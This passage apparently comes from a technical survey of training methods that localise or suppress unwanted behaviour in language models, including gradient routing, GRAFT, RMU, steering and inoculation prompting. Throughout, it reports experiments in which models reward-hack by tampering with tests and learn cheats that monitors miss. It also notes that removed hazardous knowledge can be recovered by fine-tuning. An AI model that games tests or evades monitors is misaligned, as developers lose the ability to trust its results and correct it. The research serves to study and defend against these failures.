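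To make the model forget an article, the developer stops using that article's combination of sinks. In tests, the researchers switched on the sinks of the most similar other article instead. The model then lost the facts that a model retrained without the article lacked, but kept facts that also appeared in other articles. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate.

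The researchers trained a second model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, turned off the sinks for the books, and then fine-tuned it on part of the books' text. The model relearned at about the same speed as one that had never seen the books, whereas fine-tuning reversed an ordinary unlearning method in fewer than 10 steps. On four general benchmarks, the sink design did as well as a standard model, though both were weak at this size.

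The developer has to define the sources before training. Ghosal and colleagues have no solution for a request that doesn't match a defined source, such as a request to remove one person who appears in thousands of articles. Keeping shared facts is right for a copyright claim against a single article, but a problem for hazardous knowledge. If ten articles describe the same dangerous procedure, turning off one article's sinks changes very little.

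### What routing cannot separate

Routing has the same difficulty with subjects as with articles, because some knowledge belongs to both the forget set and the retain set. In the Wikipedia model, removing biology caused a 38% penalty on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which the developer wanted to keep. REX reduced Intern-S2's accuracy on the biology and health questions of the general-knowledge test MMLU to 68.2%, while a model that had only gone through RMU scored 85.8%. The two differed by one point on the remaining questions. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that removing a capability may necessarily harm others that depend on it. They claim only that routing might achieve a better trade-off. The Wikipedia results support that claim when routing is compared with filtering, since masking removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and did less damage to related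 subjects.

Size has become less of an objection since 2024. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that their modules matched filtering closely at every size. Larger models fell further behind an ordinary model on removed subjects. However, they ran each of the two largest sizes only once, and the 5-billion-parameter model did unexpectedly well on the subject it was supposed to keep, which they attributed to their settings. Even that model is far smaller than current commercial models. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining would strengthen or weaken the separation between their modules. REX's separation survived instruction tuning. After 250 million tokens, deleting the copies still lowered the scores for hazardous knowledge by 11–39 points, depending on the model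 and on whether the subject was biology or cybersecurity. Jin and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning.

A model that lacks the knowledge may also be able to use it when it is supplied in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect that an attacker could supply the missing information this way, as researchers have found with models trained on filtered data.

A developer also has to know which data to route. Virology text is relatively easy to identify because it contains recognisable words. A habit like tampering with tests is harder, because the model only produces examples of it during reinforcement learning, and the scorer may not detect them. Cloud and colleagues tested routing in reinforcement learning only in a toy grid world.

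## Routing updates during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training data, so a developer can't label the data in advance. The data also depends on what training has rewarded so far, so if training rewards cheating, cheating takes up a growing share of it. If a monitor's output affects the reward, the model can learn to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. Routing updates may help because it can use the monitor's output without changing the reward.

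### A gridworld with few labels

Cloud and colleagues tested this idea with a tiny network that moves an agent around a 5 × 5 grid. An episode ends when the agent reaches a diamond or a ghost, or after 32 steps. The developer wants the agent to go to the diamond. The diamond's square and the ghost's square are each under oversight only with a certain probability. If the agent reaches one without oversight, the trainer learns that it reached one of the two but not which. The agent can see which squares are under oversight, so it could learn to go to the diamond only when there is oversight.

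The network contains two subnetworks, or experts, and a gate that decides how much each contributes to the next move. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching either the diamond or a ghost. When the trainer knows that the agent reached the diamond, only the diamond expert learns from the episode, and an extra loss trains the gate to choose that expert. The ghost expert learns in the same way from episodes that end at a ghost under oversight. In all other episodes, the whole network learns. After training, the researchers fix the gate so only the diamond expert chooses the moves.

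For comparison, Cloud and colleagues trained an agent without routing that got −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching any diamond or a ghost without oversight. It learned to avoid the ghost under oversight and otherwise to go to whichever square was closer, which is the best policy for that reward. Another agent learned only from episodes whose outcome the trainer knew. With less than 40% oversight, it never learned to take the shortest path to the diamond. The routed agent beat both with as little as 1% oversight, although they describe its performance at that level only as nontrivial. With 5%, it did about as well as the others with 30%.

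The routed agent still walked onto the ghost whenever the ghost lay on the shortest path to the diamond. Switching off the ghost expert had stopped it from seeking ghosts, but nothing had taught the diamond expert to avoid them. An agent that learned from a random 10% of episodes, with every outcome known, needed three to four times as many training steps to match the routed agent at 10% oversight, but eventually scored higher.

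When the researchers kept routing but replaced the gate with an equal mix of the two experts, the experts specialised early in training, but on average the difference between them faded. A gate without routing didn't reliably produce specialised experts either.

Cloud and colleagues distinguish between localising a capability and localising a disposition. In the coding example, the capability to edit a test file is hard to separate from ordinary programming skill, but the disposition to use it for cheating may be easier to separate. Removing the part responsible for that disposition creates a problem because the remaining parts must then act in situations it used to handle. Training the model further to fix this could bring the disposition back.

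### Two adapters and a monitor

Ward and colleagues developed a version of routing for language models called GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning). It works as follows:

1. Freeze the original model and add two adapters, called retain and forget. Each consists of a few new neurons in every MLP, with output weights of zero, so neither has any effect at first.
2. Let the model write responses with both adapters switched on, and score them with the ordinary reward.
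3. Run a monitor that flags responses in which it detects cheating. Unflagged responses update both adapters. Flagged responses update only the forget adapter, with twice the usual gradient.
4. Alongside this, make anchor updates. The model attempts other tasks with only the retain adapter switched on, and only that adapter learns from them. Ideally, these tasks don't allow cheating.
5. After training, delete the forget adapter.

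Ward and colleagues double the gradient for flagged responses because masking would otherwise halve their total effect on the model. Without the doubling, detected cheating would grow more slowly than undetected cheating, and the monitor would act as a mild penalty after all. The Adam optimiser rescales each step, which would undo the doubling, so the researchers base the rescaling on what the gradients would be without routing.

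The researchers also tried LoRA, a common type of adapter that adds a low-rank matrix to an existing weight matrix, and found it separated the behaviours less well. In the limiting case, two such adapters add two free matrices to the same weights, and every unflagged response changes both identically. This is again the model $f = (a+b)x$, with matrices in place of $a$ and $b$. Adapters made of new neurons have their own input and output weights, so they can respond to different inputs.

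An example with four responses to one problem shows how GRAFT differs from a penalty. Suppose the first response solves the problem honestly, the second cheats and the monitor detects it, the third cheats undetected, and the fourth fails. The ordinary rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. A penalty of 2 for detected cheating changes the second reward to −1. GRAFT keeps the ordinary rewards but subtracts from each the average reward of only the unflagged responses.

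| Response | Advantage with a penalty | Advantage with GRAFT | Adapters that learn in GRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | +0.90 | +0.77 | Both |
| Detected cheat | −1.51 | +0.77 | Forget only, at double strength |
| Undetected cheat | +0.90 | +0.77 | Both |
| Failure | −0.30 | −1.54 | Both |

Under the penalty, the model earns more reward by switching from the detected cheat to the undetected one, but it gains nothing by switching under GRAFT because both cheats earn the same reward. The undetected cheat still updates the retain adapter as strongly as the honest solution does, so GRAFT works only if the model rarely produces undetected cheats or if something reduces their effect on the retain adapter.

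### Qwen3-8B on the Countdown problems

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT in Khalifa and colleagues' Countdown environment. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the same lightly contaminated data, after which it cheated on 4.7% of problems. The model could cheat in several ways. The monitor caught every case in which it replaced the test with one that always passes, but no other kind of cheating. The anchor updates used LeetCode programming problems. To measure honest skill, the researchers also gave the models a version of the task with no files to tamper with.

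| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Trains on the ordinary reward | Cheated on most problems. Two of three runs collapsed, and average skill on the clean task fell far below the starting model's |
| Reward penalty | Lowers the reward for detected cheating | Detected cheating vanished, but another kind rose to about 26% |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds a prompt that allows or requests cheating, then removes it after training | Cheated less, but not never, and did worse on the clean task than GRAFT |
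| Preventative steering | Adds a cheating direction to the activations during training, then removes it | Cheated less, but not never, and did worse on the clean task than GRAFT |
| Anchor tasks only | Trains only on LeetCode | Didn't learn to cheat, but improved only slightly on the clean task |
| GRAFT without routing | Updates both adapters on every response, then deletes one | About as good as GRAFT on the clean task, but cheated on roughly 22% |
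| GRAFT | Routes flagged responses to the forget adapter, then deletes it | Cheated on up to 38% before deletion and almost never afterwards |

After deletion, the GRAFT models cheated on 1.6% of problems on average, less often than the model they started from. Ward and colleagues report a gain of about 16 percentage points on the clean task, but a table in their appendix shows a rise from 60.2% to 79.2%, a gain of 19 points.

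A developer who could see only the reward and the detected cheating would have judged the penalised model the best of the baselines, though it cheated on more than a quarter of the problems. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) similarly found that a learnable pattern in a monitor's errors can matter more than its overall accuracy, and that careful design can make penalties work better.

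The comparison without routing is the most informative about selection. When both halves of the added neurons had learned from the same responses, deleting one half didn't remove the cheating. Routing made the deletion effective without changing the reward. However, the undetected kinds of cheating never became common while GRAFT was running, so the retain adapter had few chances to learn them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if it did.

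GRAFT's lead over inoculation prompting is also less secure than it looks in the table. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for GRAFT, the penalty and preventative steering, but not for inoculation prompting. In another version of the task, half the prompts told the model that the test was read-only, and tampering earned nothing on those prompts. In that version, all the methods reached roughly the same skill on the clean task, and inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on cheating too.

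The forget adapter learned something broader than the cheat it was trained on, though it depended heavily on a familiar format. Khalifa and colleagues had found that cheating learned on Countdown can carry over to other coding tasks, and Ward and colleagues tested this in a version of LeetCode that allowed cheating. With both adapters on, the model cheated on 39.6% of problems, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. It mostly wrote the expected answers directly into its solutions, which is impossible in Countdown. Deleting the forget adapter reduced the rate to 9.9%. But in four of five other versions of the prompts, the model with both adapters cheated about as often as the starting model, and deleting the forget adapter lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points.

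### Six toy environments

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT by training SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, in six toy environments. In one, the model answers simple questions, such as what colour a banana is. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. On questions about colour, it also receives 0.1 for each filler word it adds, such as "actually". The monitor flags three of the four rewarded filler words. In every environment, the model can cheat on half the prompts, and the monitor misses some form of cheating.

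Both penalising detected cheats and filtering them out left the model cheating almost entirely in undetected ways. GRAFT reduced total cheating more than any alternative, and the final models were still better at the real task than the original model. Before deletion, the models used both detected and undetected cheats, so this experiment tests the retain adapter better than the Countdown experiment does.

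In this experiment, though, the monitor did affect the reward for some responses. Ward and colleagues had trouble finding suitable anchor tasks for such a small model, so their anchor responses, a fifth of the total, came from the same environment, with only the retain adapter on and a penalty for detected cheating. Training therefore somewhat favored changes to the retain adapter that helped it evade the monitor, though much less than it would have with a penalty on every response.

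The researchers also made the monitor miss more cheats. At the lowest setting, it flagged a random 10% of the cheats it could otherwise detect. GRAFT led to less cheating than a penalty at every setting, and often reduced it a lot even at 10%, but it often did worse than the penalty on the real task. Missing cheats at random is less of a problem than consistently missing one kind, because the flagged cheats still resemble the missed ones.

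### A supervised test with 32 billion parameters

The largest experiment used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on records of stronger models doing coding tasks at a command line. Half of the records contained cheating. The researchers labelled a random fifth of the cheating records, or 10% of all the data, so about 44% of the unlabelled records still contained cheating. Labelled records updated only the forget adapter, and unlabelled ones updated both adapters, apart from a random 1% used as anchors.

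The researchers tested the models on 99 new tasks that allowed cheating, with and without a prompt that told the model to cheat. With this prompt, the GRAFT model never cheated. The original model and a model trained only on honest records (oracle filtering) each cheated on roughly 30% of tasks. The GRAFT model solved tasks correctly as often as the oracle-filtered model did. A model trained on all the records without routing cheated on roughly 80% of tasks, even after the researchers deleted one of its adapters.

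GRAFT had a clear advantage only when someone asked the model to cheat. Without such a request, almost every method cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, including GRAFT without routing, which also solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT did. Only the models that had learned from the unlabelled cheats with no other safeguard cheated more often. Ward and colleagues point out that developers don't always want a model to refuse a request to cheat.

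Each method had a single training run, so the experiment doesn't show how much results vary between runs. Even for this one model, zero cheats in 99 tasks would be compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3%. The labeled cheats were also a random sample, whereas a real monitor would tend to find the obvious ones.

### Three possible explanations

Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why undetected cheats might have little effect on the retain adapter.

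The model may produce few undetected cheats in the first place, because once it can earn full reward through detected cheating, it has little to gain from exploring other kinds. This fits the Countdown experiment, where the undetected kinds didn't emerge. It can't explain the 32-billion-parameter experiment, because the training data were fixed. It also doesn't explain the toy environments in which the model kept producing undetected cheats throughout training.

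Another possibility is inoculation. If training the forget adapter on detected cheats also raises the complete model's probability of undetected cheats, those cheats produce smaller gradients when they appear, and the retain adapter learns less from them.

In the supervised experiment, this effect could even push the retain adapter away from cheating. Take 100 records, of which 50 are honest, 40 are unlabelled cheats and 10 are labelled cheats. Suppose each adapter simply adds one number to the log-odds that the model cheats, and that the complete model currently cheats half the time. With the cross-entropy loss, each cheat then pushes the log-odds up by ½, and each honest record pushes them down by ½. The total pushes, ignoring anchors, are

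$$\text{retain: } \tfrac{40}{2} - \tfrac{50}{2} = -5, \qquad \text{forget: } \tfrac{40}{2} - \tfrac{50}{2} + 2\cdot\tfrac{10}{2} = +5$$

Training steadily shifts the retain adapter away from cheating and the forget adapter towards it. These shifts cancel in the complete model, which keeps cheating half the time, matching the rate in its training data. Deleting the forget adapter leaves a model that cheats less than the original. Training only on honest records would shift the model away from cheating much less, because the original model rarely cheats without being told to and already assigns high probability to honest records.

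This effect may explain why GRAFT outperformed oracle filtering when the prompt asked for cheating. A real adapter contains far more than one number, so the calculation shows only that the effect is possible. If it does occur, the retain adapter counteracts cheating, while the original model's ability to cheat remains in the frozen weights.

The supervised experiment compared GRAFT with inoculation adapters, which use a similar idea without routing. The researchers first trained a forget adapter on the labelled cheats alone, froze it, and then trained the retain adapter on the unlabelled records. According to *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, the basic version of this method suppresses unwanted traits better than several alternatives but preserves wanted ones less well. GRAFT outperformed the inoculation adapters, which Ward and colleagues take as a sign that inoculation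 by a fixed adapter doesn't fully explain GRAFT's results.

The remaining explanation is absorption, in which undetected cheats mostly strengthen cheating features that the forget adapter already has. The evidence for this is weak. Ward and colleagues looked for the gradient separation that Shilov and colleagues had reported, but didn't find a strong separation in exploratory runs in the toy environments.

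The kind of monitor a developer needs depends on which explanation is right. If GRAFT works mainly because detected cheating crowds out the other kinds, the monitor needs to catch the kind that is easiest for the model. If GRAFT works through inoculation or absorption, it can still work when the monitor misses common kinds of cheating, as long as those kinds share enough structure with the ones the monitor catches.

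### How GRAFT can fail

GRAFT sometimes fails to remove the cheating. In three toy environments, Ward and colleagues swapped the cheats that the monitor could and couldn't detect. GRAFT still removed most of the cheating in two of them, but in the third, which involved adding numbers, the final model cheated on about 60% of the prompts that allowed it. What the forget adapter had learned from the detected cheats apparently didn't carry over to the undetected ones. A developer would have trouble noticing this, since the monitor would also miss the remaining cheats after training.

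GRAFT can also reduce the model's skill at the real task. Honest responses update both adapters, so some of what the model learns from them is stored in the forget adapter and is lost when that adapter is removed. The two-path model $f = a_1b_1 + a_2b_2$ has the same problem. If the two paths start out equal and always learn together, deleting one removes half of what they learned.

The outcome is worse if the model stops producing honest solutions altogether. In a harder version of a toy environment about sorting numbers, only a subtle feature of the prompt indicated whether cheating would be rewarded. The model attempted to cheat on every prompt and never learned to sort. GRAFT doesn't change the reward, so it gave the model no incentive to try anything else. A penalty for detected cheating did slightly better because it made honest attempts worthwhile on more prompts.

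Anchor updates can protect the model's skills because they train it in the form the developer will release. Leaving them out made no significant difference in the Countdown experiment, but in the toy environments it reduced performance on the real task to nearly zero in two cases and to below the original model's level in a third. Good anchor tasks may be hard to find, because they have to resemble the target task without allowing the same cheating. Ward and colleagues suggest using easier tasks that a developer can check. If an anchor task allows cheating, reinforcement learning can train that cheating directly into the adapter the developer plans to keep.

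### When to route and when to penalise

A penalty is the better choice when the monitor makes few exploitable errors, because it directly discourages cheating and leaves the model free to practise the real task. Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalties backfire, and they didn't measure how often this happens in practice. Their reinforcement learning experiments also used simple rule-based monitors and tasks that the model completes in one response. A language model used as a monitor might fail in less regular ways, and an agent working over many steps could mix honest work and cheating in the same trajectory. GRAFT would then send the whole trajectory, including the honest work, to the forget adapter.

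Developers can also combine penalties with routing, as Ward and colleagues did in the toy environments. Developers with several monitors could use the most reliable ones for penalties and the others for routing. The reward gives the model no incentive to evade a monitor that is used only for routing.

Some methods need no monitor during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* adds a loss that keeps the model's token predictions on the prompt close to those of a reference model, but lets its predictions on the response change. In three tasks where ordinary training led to cheating rates of up to 100%, this kept them below 3%, with task accuracy as good as before or better. The loss doesn't depend on whether a response cheated, so the model has no monitor to evade. However, the method doesn't create a separate part that a developer could inspect or delete.

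## Training on internal activations as well as outcomes

Gradient routing controls which parameters the training data can change, but it doesn't specify what those parameters should compute. Developers can also use a network's activations in training by including them in the loss, altering them during the forward pass, or using them to decide how much credit a token or response gets.

### Swapping activations between inputs

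Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, train a network to carry out a computation that they specify in advance. Their method, interchange intervention training (IIT), starts from a causal model, which is a small program with named intermediate variables. The researchers assign each variable to some of the network's activations. They then run the network on one input, the base $b$, but overwrite the activations assigned to a variable with their values from another input, the source $s$. They make the same swap in the program, and its output becomes the network's target:

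$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(\mathcal C_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b),\;\mathcal N_{H\leftarrow H(s)}(b)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal C$ is the program, $V$ is one of its variables, $\mathcal N$ is the network, and $H$ is the set of activations assigned to $V$.

In their smallest example, the program outputs true when two inputs are both 1. The network computes

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1+0.05x_2,\quad h_2=0.05x_1+0.5x_2,\quad y=h_1+h_2-1$$

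and answers true when $y$ is positive, which is right for all four inputs. The researchers want $h_1$ to represent $x_1$ and $h_2$ to represent $x_2$. Take the base $(0,1)$ and replace $h_1$ with its value from the source $(1,0)$. The program now has two 1s and outputs true. The network has $h_1=0.45$ and $h_2=0.5$, so $y$ is −0.05 and it answers false. Six of the 32 possible swaps go wrong. A single gradient step on this one corrects all six, and the network's ordinary answers stay the same, so a test of its outputs would show no difference.

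The loss also discourages the network from keeping a backup copy of $x_1$ elsewhere, because a swap would leave that copy unchanged and the output could be wrong.

Geiger and colleagues also tried a harder task, using pictures of four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. Certain digits never appeared in certain positions during training, and the test used those missing combinations. The researchers assigned each quarter of an early layer to the digit beneath it. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the program's answer.

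| Training | Correct answers on the test | Interchange accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, plus a loss for predicting each digit from its assigned activations | 0% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary, plus pictures with swapped quarters | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| IIT | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| IIT, plus the digit-prediction loss | 96.0% | 96.6% |

The digit-prediction loss rewards the network for having the right information in the right place, but on its own it did not improve test accuracy. IIT also requires the network to use that information. It worked here only when it swapped activations between positions as well as between pictures, which teaches the network to treat a 2 in one corner like a 2 in another. Without the swaps between positions, the network got 0.1% of the test right.

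Adding pictures with swapped quarters did nearly as well, so this task is weak evidence that training needs access to activations. There is better evidence from a language task in which BERT, an early language model, had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. With extra training examples, BERT answered perfectly but had very low interchange accuracy, whereas IIT brought both measures to nearly 100% when the researchers chose a suitable layer.

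Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss reaches zero, the program correctly describes the causal role of the assigned activations. In practice, the loss stays above zero. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) notes that the choice of activations also matters. In the digit task, assigning the variables to layers closer to the output didn't work.

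The main limitation, which *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) stresses, is that a researcher has to supply the program. A program for choosing among four digits is easy to write, but to stop a model from tampering with tests, a developer would need one that describes honest programming, or at least the decision to edit a test.

### Scrambling activations on chosen data

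RMU, the unlearning method in several of the earlier comparisons, needs no causal model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it along with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge (one version of their paper calls the method CUT). It minimises

$$\mathbb E_{x_f}\lVert h_\ell(x_f)-c\,u\rVert^2+\beta\,\mathbb E_{x_r}\lVert h_\ell(x_r)-h^{0}_\ell(x_r)\rVert^2$$

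where $x_f$ is text from the forget set, $x_r$ is text from the retain set, and $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for each token. $h^0_\ell$ is the same activation in a frozen copy of the original model. The vector $u$ is a random direction of length 1, $c$ sets the length of the target, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss protects the retain set. On hazardous text, training pushes every token's activation towards the same meaningless vector.

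The developer chooses the target layer and which layers to update, as *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a later variant that scales the target activation to the size of the original activation. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that a random direction is unselective, and proposes another later variant that pushes activations only along the dimensions that matter most for the forget set.

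Any change that scrambles layer $\ell$'s activations on the forget set is enough for RMU, so the method doesn't require locating the component that holds the knowledge, and its loss does little to target that component. Weights after layer $\ell$ can't affect the activations there, so their gradient is zero and training leaves any knowledge they hold intact.

Further training often recovers the knowledge that RMU was meant to remove, although Li and colleagues reported that neither linear probes nor adversarial attacks did. Jin and colleagues found that fine-tuning on text without any life science undid most of RMU's effect on the biology questions. That text can't have taught the model much hazardous biology, so most of the knowledge must have survived.

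### Removing a direction or adding it

Other methods keep the ordinary loss but alter the forward pass during training. Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced one, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), in 2025. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as removing an unwanted concept from the residual stream in both the forward and the backward pass. For a single direction $d$, the forward pass subtracts the part of the stream $h$ along $d$, as in direction ablation, and the backward pass does the same to the gradient. Later weights therefore can't learn to read the concept, and the gradient doesn't train earlier weights to write it along $d$. After training, the developer stops removing the direction.

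Suppose a model computes $f=ax_1+bx_2$, where $x_1$ is an unwanted feature and $x_2$ is a wanted one. Both features equal 1 in all the training data, the target is 2, and both weights start at 0. Ordinary training gives $a=b=1$. If the developer sets $x_1$ to 0 during training, $a$ stays at 0 and $b$ rises to 2. The two models give the same output on the training data, but when only the unwanted feature is present, the ordinary model outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. Setting $x_1$ to 0 works here because the wanted feature can produce the whole target by itself.

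Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the opposite. It adds the unwanted direction during training:

$$h \leftarrow h+c\,v$$

The vector $v$ is a persona vector, a direction associated with a trait such as sycophancy. Researchers find it by comparing activations from examples with and without the trait. After training, the developer stops adding $v$.

It may seem odd that adding a trait can prevent a model from learning it. The reason is that training responds to error. Suppose the data show the trait at strength 1, the model's weights produce it at strength $a$, and the added vector contributes $s$. With the loss $\tfrac12(a+s-1)^2$, training stops at

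$$a = 1-s$$

Without the vector, training raises $a$ from 0 to 1. If $s$ is 0.6, $a$ rises only to 0.4, and if $s$ is 1, there is no error and $a$ stays at 0. Once the developer removes the vector, only $a$ is left. If the vector is too strong, with $s=1.5$, training would lower $a$ to −0.5, so the finished model would be shifted away from the trait.

The other behaviours in the data still produce errors, so the model learns them as usual. But if the vector also produces a behaviour the developer wants, the model will learn less of that behaviour too.

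### Inoculation with prompts and adapters

An instruction in the prompt can also supply the unwanted trait. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on solutions to maths problems rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. During training, they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each example. When tested without that instruction, the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. In another experiment, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. When they added the instruction only to the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

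The argument about error takes a slightly different form for a language model's token probabilities. With cross-entropy loss, a training example pushes up the log-odds of its next token by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If an instruction raises $p$ from 0.01 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1.

Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by first training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write in capitals when the prompt called it Alice and in Spanish when the prompt called it Bob. A prompt that relied on such an association worked as an inoculation only after this training. In a different paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Nevan Wichers and colleagues similarly found that instructions that bring out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training leave less of it afterwards.

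But a smaller error is probably not the whole explanation. The model may also learn to show the trait when a certain kind of instruction is present. In the coupling formula, $K$ between prompts with and without the instruction may be small, so what the model learns in one case carries over only weakly to the other. Tan and colleagues used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to prevent most of the emergent misalignment from insecure code, but the instruction "You write insecure code" could still bring it out. Riché and colleagues found that even a negated prompt, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant", could bring out misalignment in models trained with inoculation prompts.

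Inoculation adapters instead supply the trait through frozen weights that the developer removes after training. Riché and colleagues looked for such hidden triggers in three settings and found that the basic version added none. An automated search with another model also found none beyond those in the original model, though it covered only two of the settings.

Riché and colleagues also trained models with a random adapter of the same size in place of the one that carried the trait. These models learned the trait about as much as models with no adapter. An adapter for an unrelated trait reduced the learning somewhat, but much less than the adapter for the trait itself. The effect therefore depends mainly on supplying the trait rather than on disturbing the network.

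The researchers compared the methods in nine settings, with models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each setting's data combined a wanted trait, such as answering in French, with an unwanted one, such as harmful advice. CAFT did worse on average than inoculation prompting and preventative steering. The basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but also weakened the wanted ones. A version with learned gates, which can reduce the adapter's effect on each token, kept about as much of the wanted traits as preventative steering did and suppressed the unwanted ones more. The confidence intervals were wide and the ranking varied between settings, so the averages don't reliably predict the result in any one case.

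Prompts have a clearer weakness when the model can't or won't follow them. In one setting, the training data included French in a letter-shifting cipher that the model couldn't produce on request. Inoculation prompting didn't stop the model from learning the cipher, but all three kinds of adapter largely did. Preventative steering worked well in two of three such settings.

### Side effects of preventative steering

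A persona vector may change more than the trait it is named after. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data showing sycophancy or hallucination, using steering strengths $c$ from 0 to 3. They then measured the trait and how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench.

| Model | Trait in the data | Trait score at the strongest steering | HarmBench compliance, without steering → strongest steering |
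|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Trait scores were between 89% and 100% without steering, so steering only partly prevented the models from learning the traits. Steering with the hallucination vector had a much larger effect on refusals. Most of that effect came at strengths of up to 1.25, where the hallucination trait score was still at least 96%.

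Tang and colleagues suggest that training on the hallucination data weakened refusals, and that steering counteracted this. That fits the argument about error, because if the vector also makes a model more willing to comply, training on the data pushes the weights less toward compliance. The side effect was mostly welcome here, but a developer who intended to change only hallucination would have changed another behavior more than hallucination. Each result comes from a single run.

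### Using features to assign credit

In reinforcement learning, activations can help determine which tokens should receive credit. *SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a pretrained, frozen sparse autoencoder to adjust GRPO's uniform advantage token by token.

For each question, the model writes several responses, and the usual checker marks them right or wrong. The autoencoder turns each token's activation into a list of features. SAEPO compares that list with those of the tokens in the other responses to the same question. Let $s_t^+$ be token $t$'s average similarity to the correct responses and $s_t^-$ its average similarity to the incorrect ones. The adjusted advantage is

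$$A_t=A+\alpha\,\hat S_t,\qquad S_t=\rho\,(s_t^+-s_t^-)$$

where $A$ is the ordinary advantage, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\hat S_t$ is $S_t$ after standardising over the batch. The factor $\rho$ is 1 if half of the responses are correct and falls as the split becomes less even. With two correct responses out of eight, it is 0.5.

| Model | Maths average, GRPO → with SAEPO | Code average, GRPO → with SAEPO |
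|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 35.6% → 38.7% | 8.5% → 9.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 48.4% → 50.0% | 12.1% → 17.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Base | 35.3% → 41.9% | 8.3% → 10.3% |

All six averages also improved with GSPO, a variant of GRPO. Some of the gains come from few problems. For example, nearly half of the smallest model's gain in maths came from solving seven more problems in one competition set.

The researchers also tested whether the features themselves helped. In the smallest model, using the raw activations gave a maths average of 36.5%, and reversing the sign of the adjustment lowered it to 25.5%. In another test, they changed one step in existing solutions. Introducing an error lowered the score of the edited tokens by 0.58 standard deviations, while correcting an error raised it by only 0.16. The score therefore responds to whether a step is right, though more strongly to new errors than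 to corrections.

Like VICT, SAEPO only refines the error that backpropagation starts from. It also inherits the checker's mistakes. In the Countdown environment, a response that rewrites the test would count as correct, so tokens that resemble those in other responses that cheated successfully could get extra credit.

*VSPO* (2026) uses steering vectors during reinforcement learning with GRPO to vary the model's behaviour, so that reinforcement can make the steered behaviour last.

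### Probes as a reward

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses activations to calculate the reward itself. The researchers, at the interpretability company Goodfire, wanted to reduce false claims in long answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT. Checking each claim with a web search is slow and expensive, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro do this for a set of examples, then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts.

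One probe finds factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false. When a claim looks false, the model has to decide in a separate conversation whether to keep, retract or correct it. Further probes score the retraction or correction. The reward is that score multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance, which the original Gemma writes as text.

The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which reduced false claims in the rest of the answer. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and only 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims without help. Training also improved the corrections, but most of the reduction depends on running the probes alongside the model.

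Scoring the first 300 training steps with this method cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search throughout. The probes also contain information that is hard to elicit from the model in words. Using them to choose the best of 256 corrections gave a success rate nearly 15 points higher than using Gemma's verbal ratings.

The side effects seem small. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it didn't reduce errors by making fewer claims. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks were mostly unchanged, though MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

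### When a measurement becomes a target

A common objection to these methods is that adding an internal measurement to the objective makes that measurement one more outcome, and training may improve it without changing the network in the intended way.

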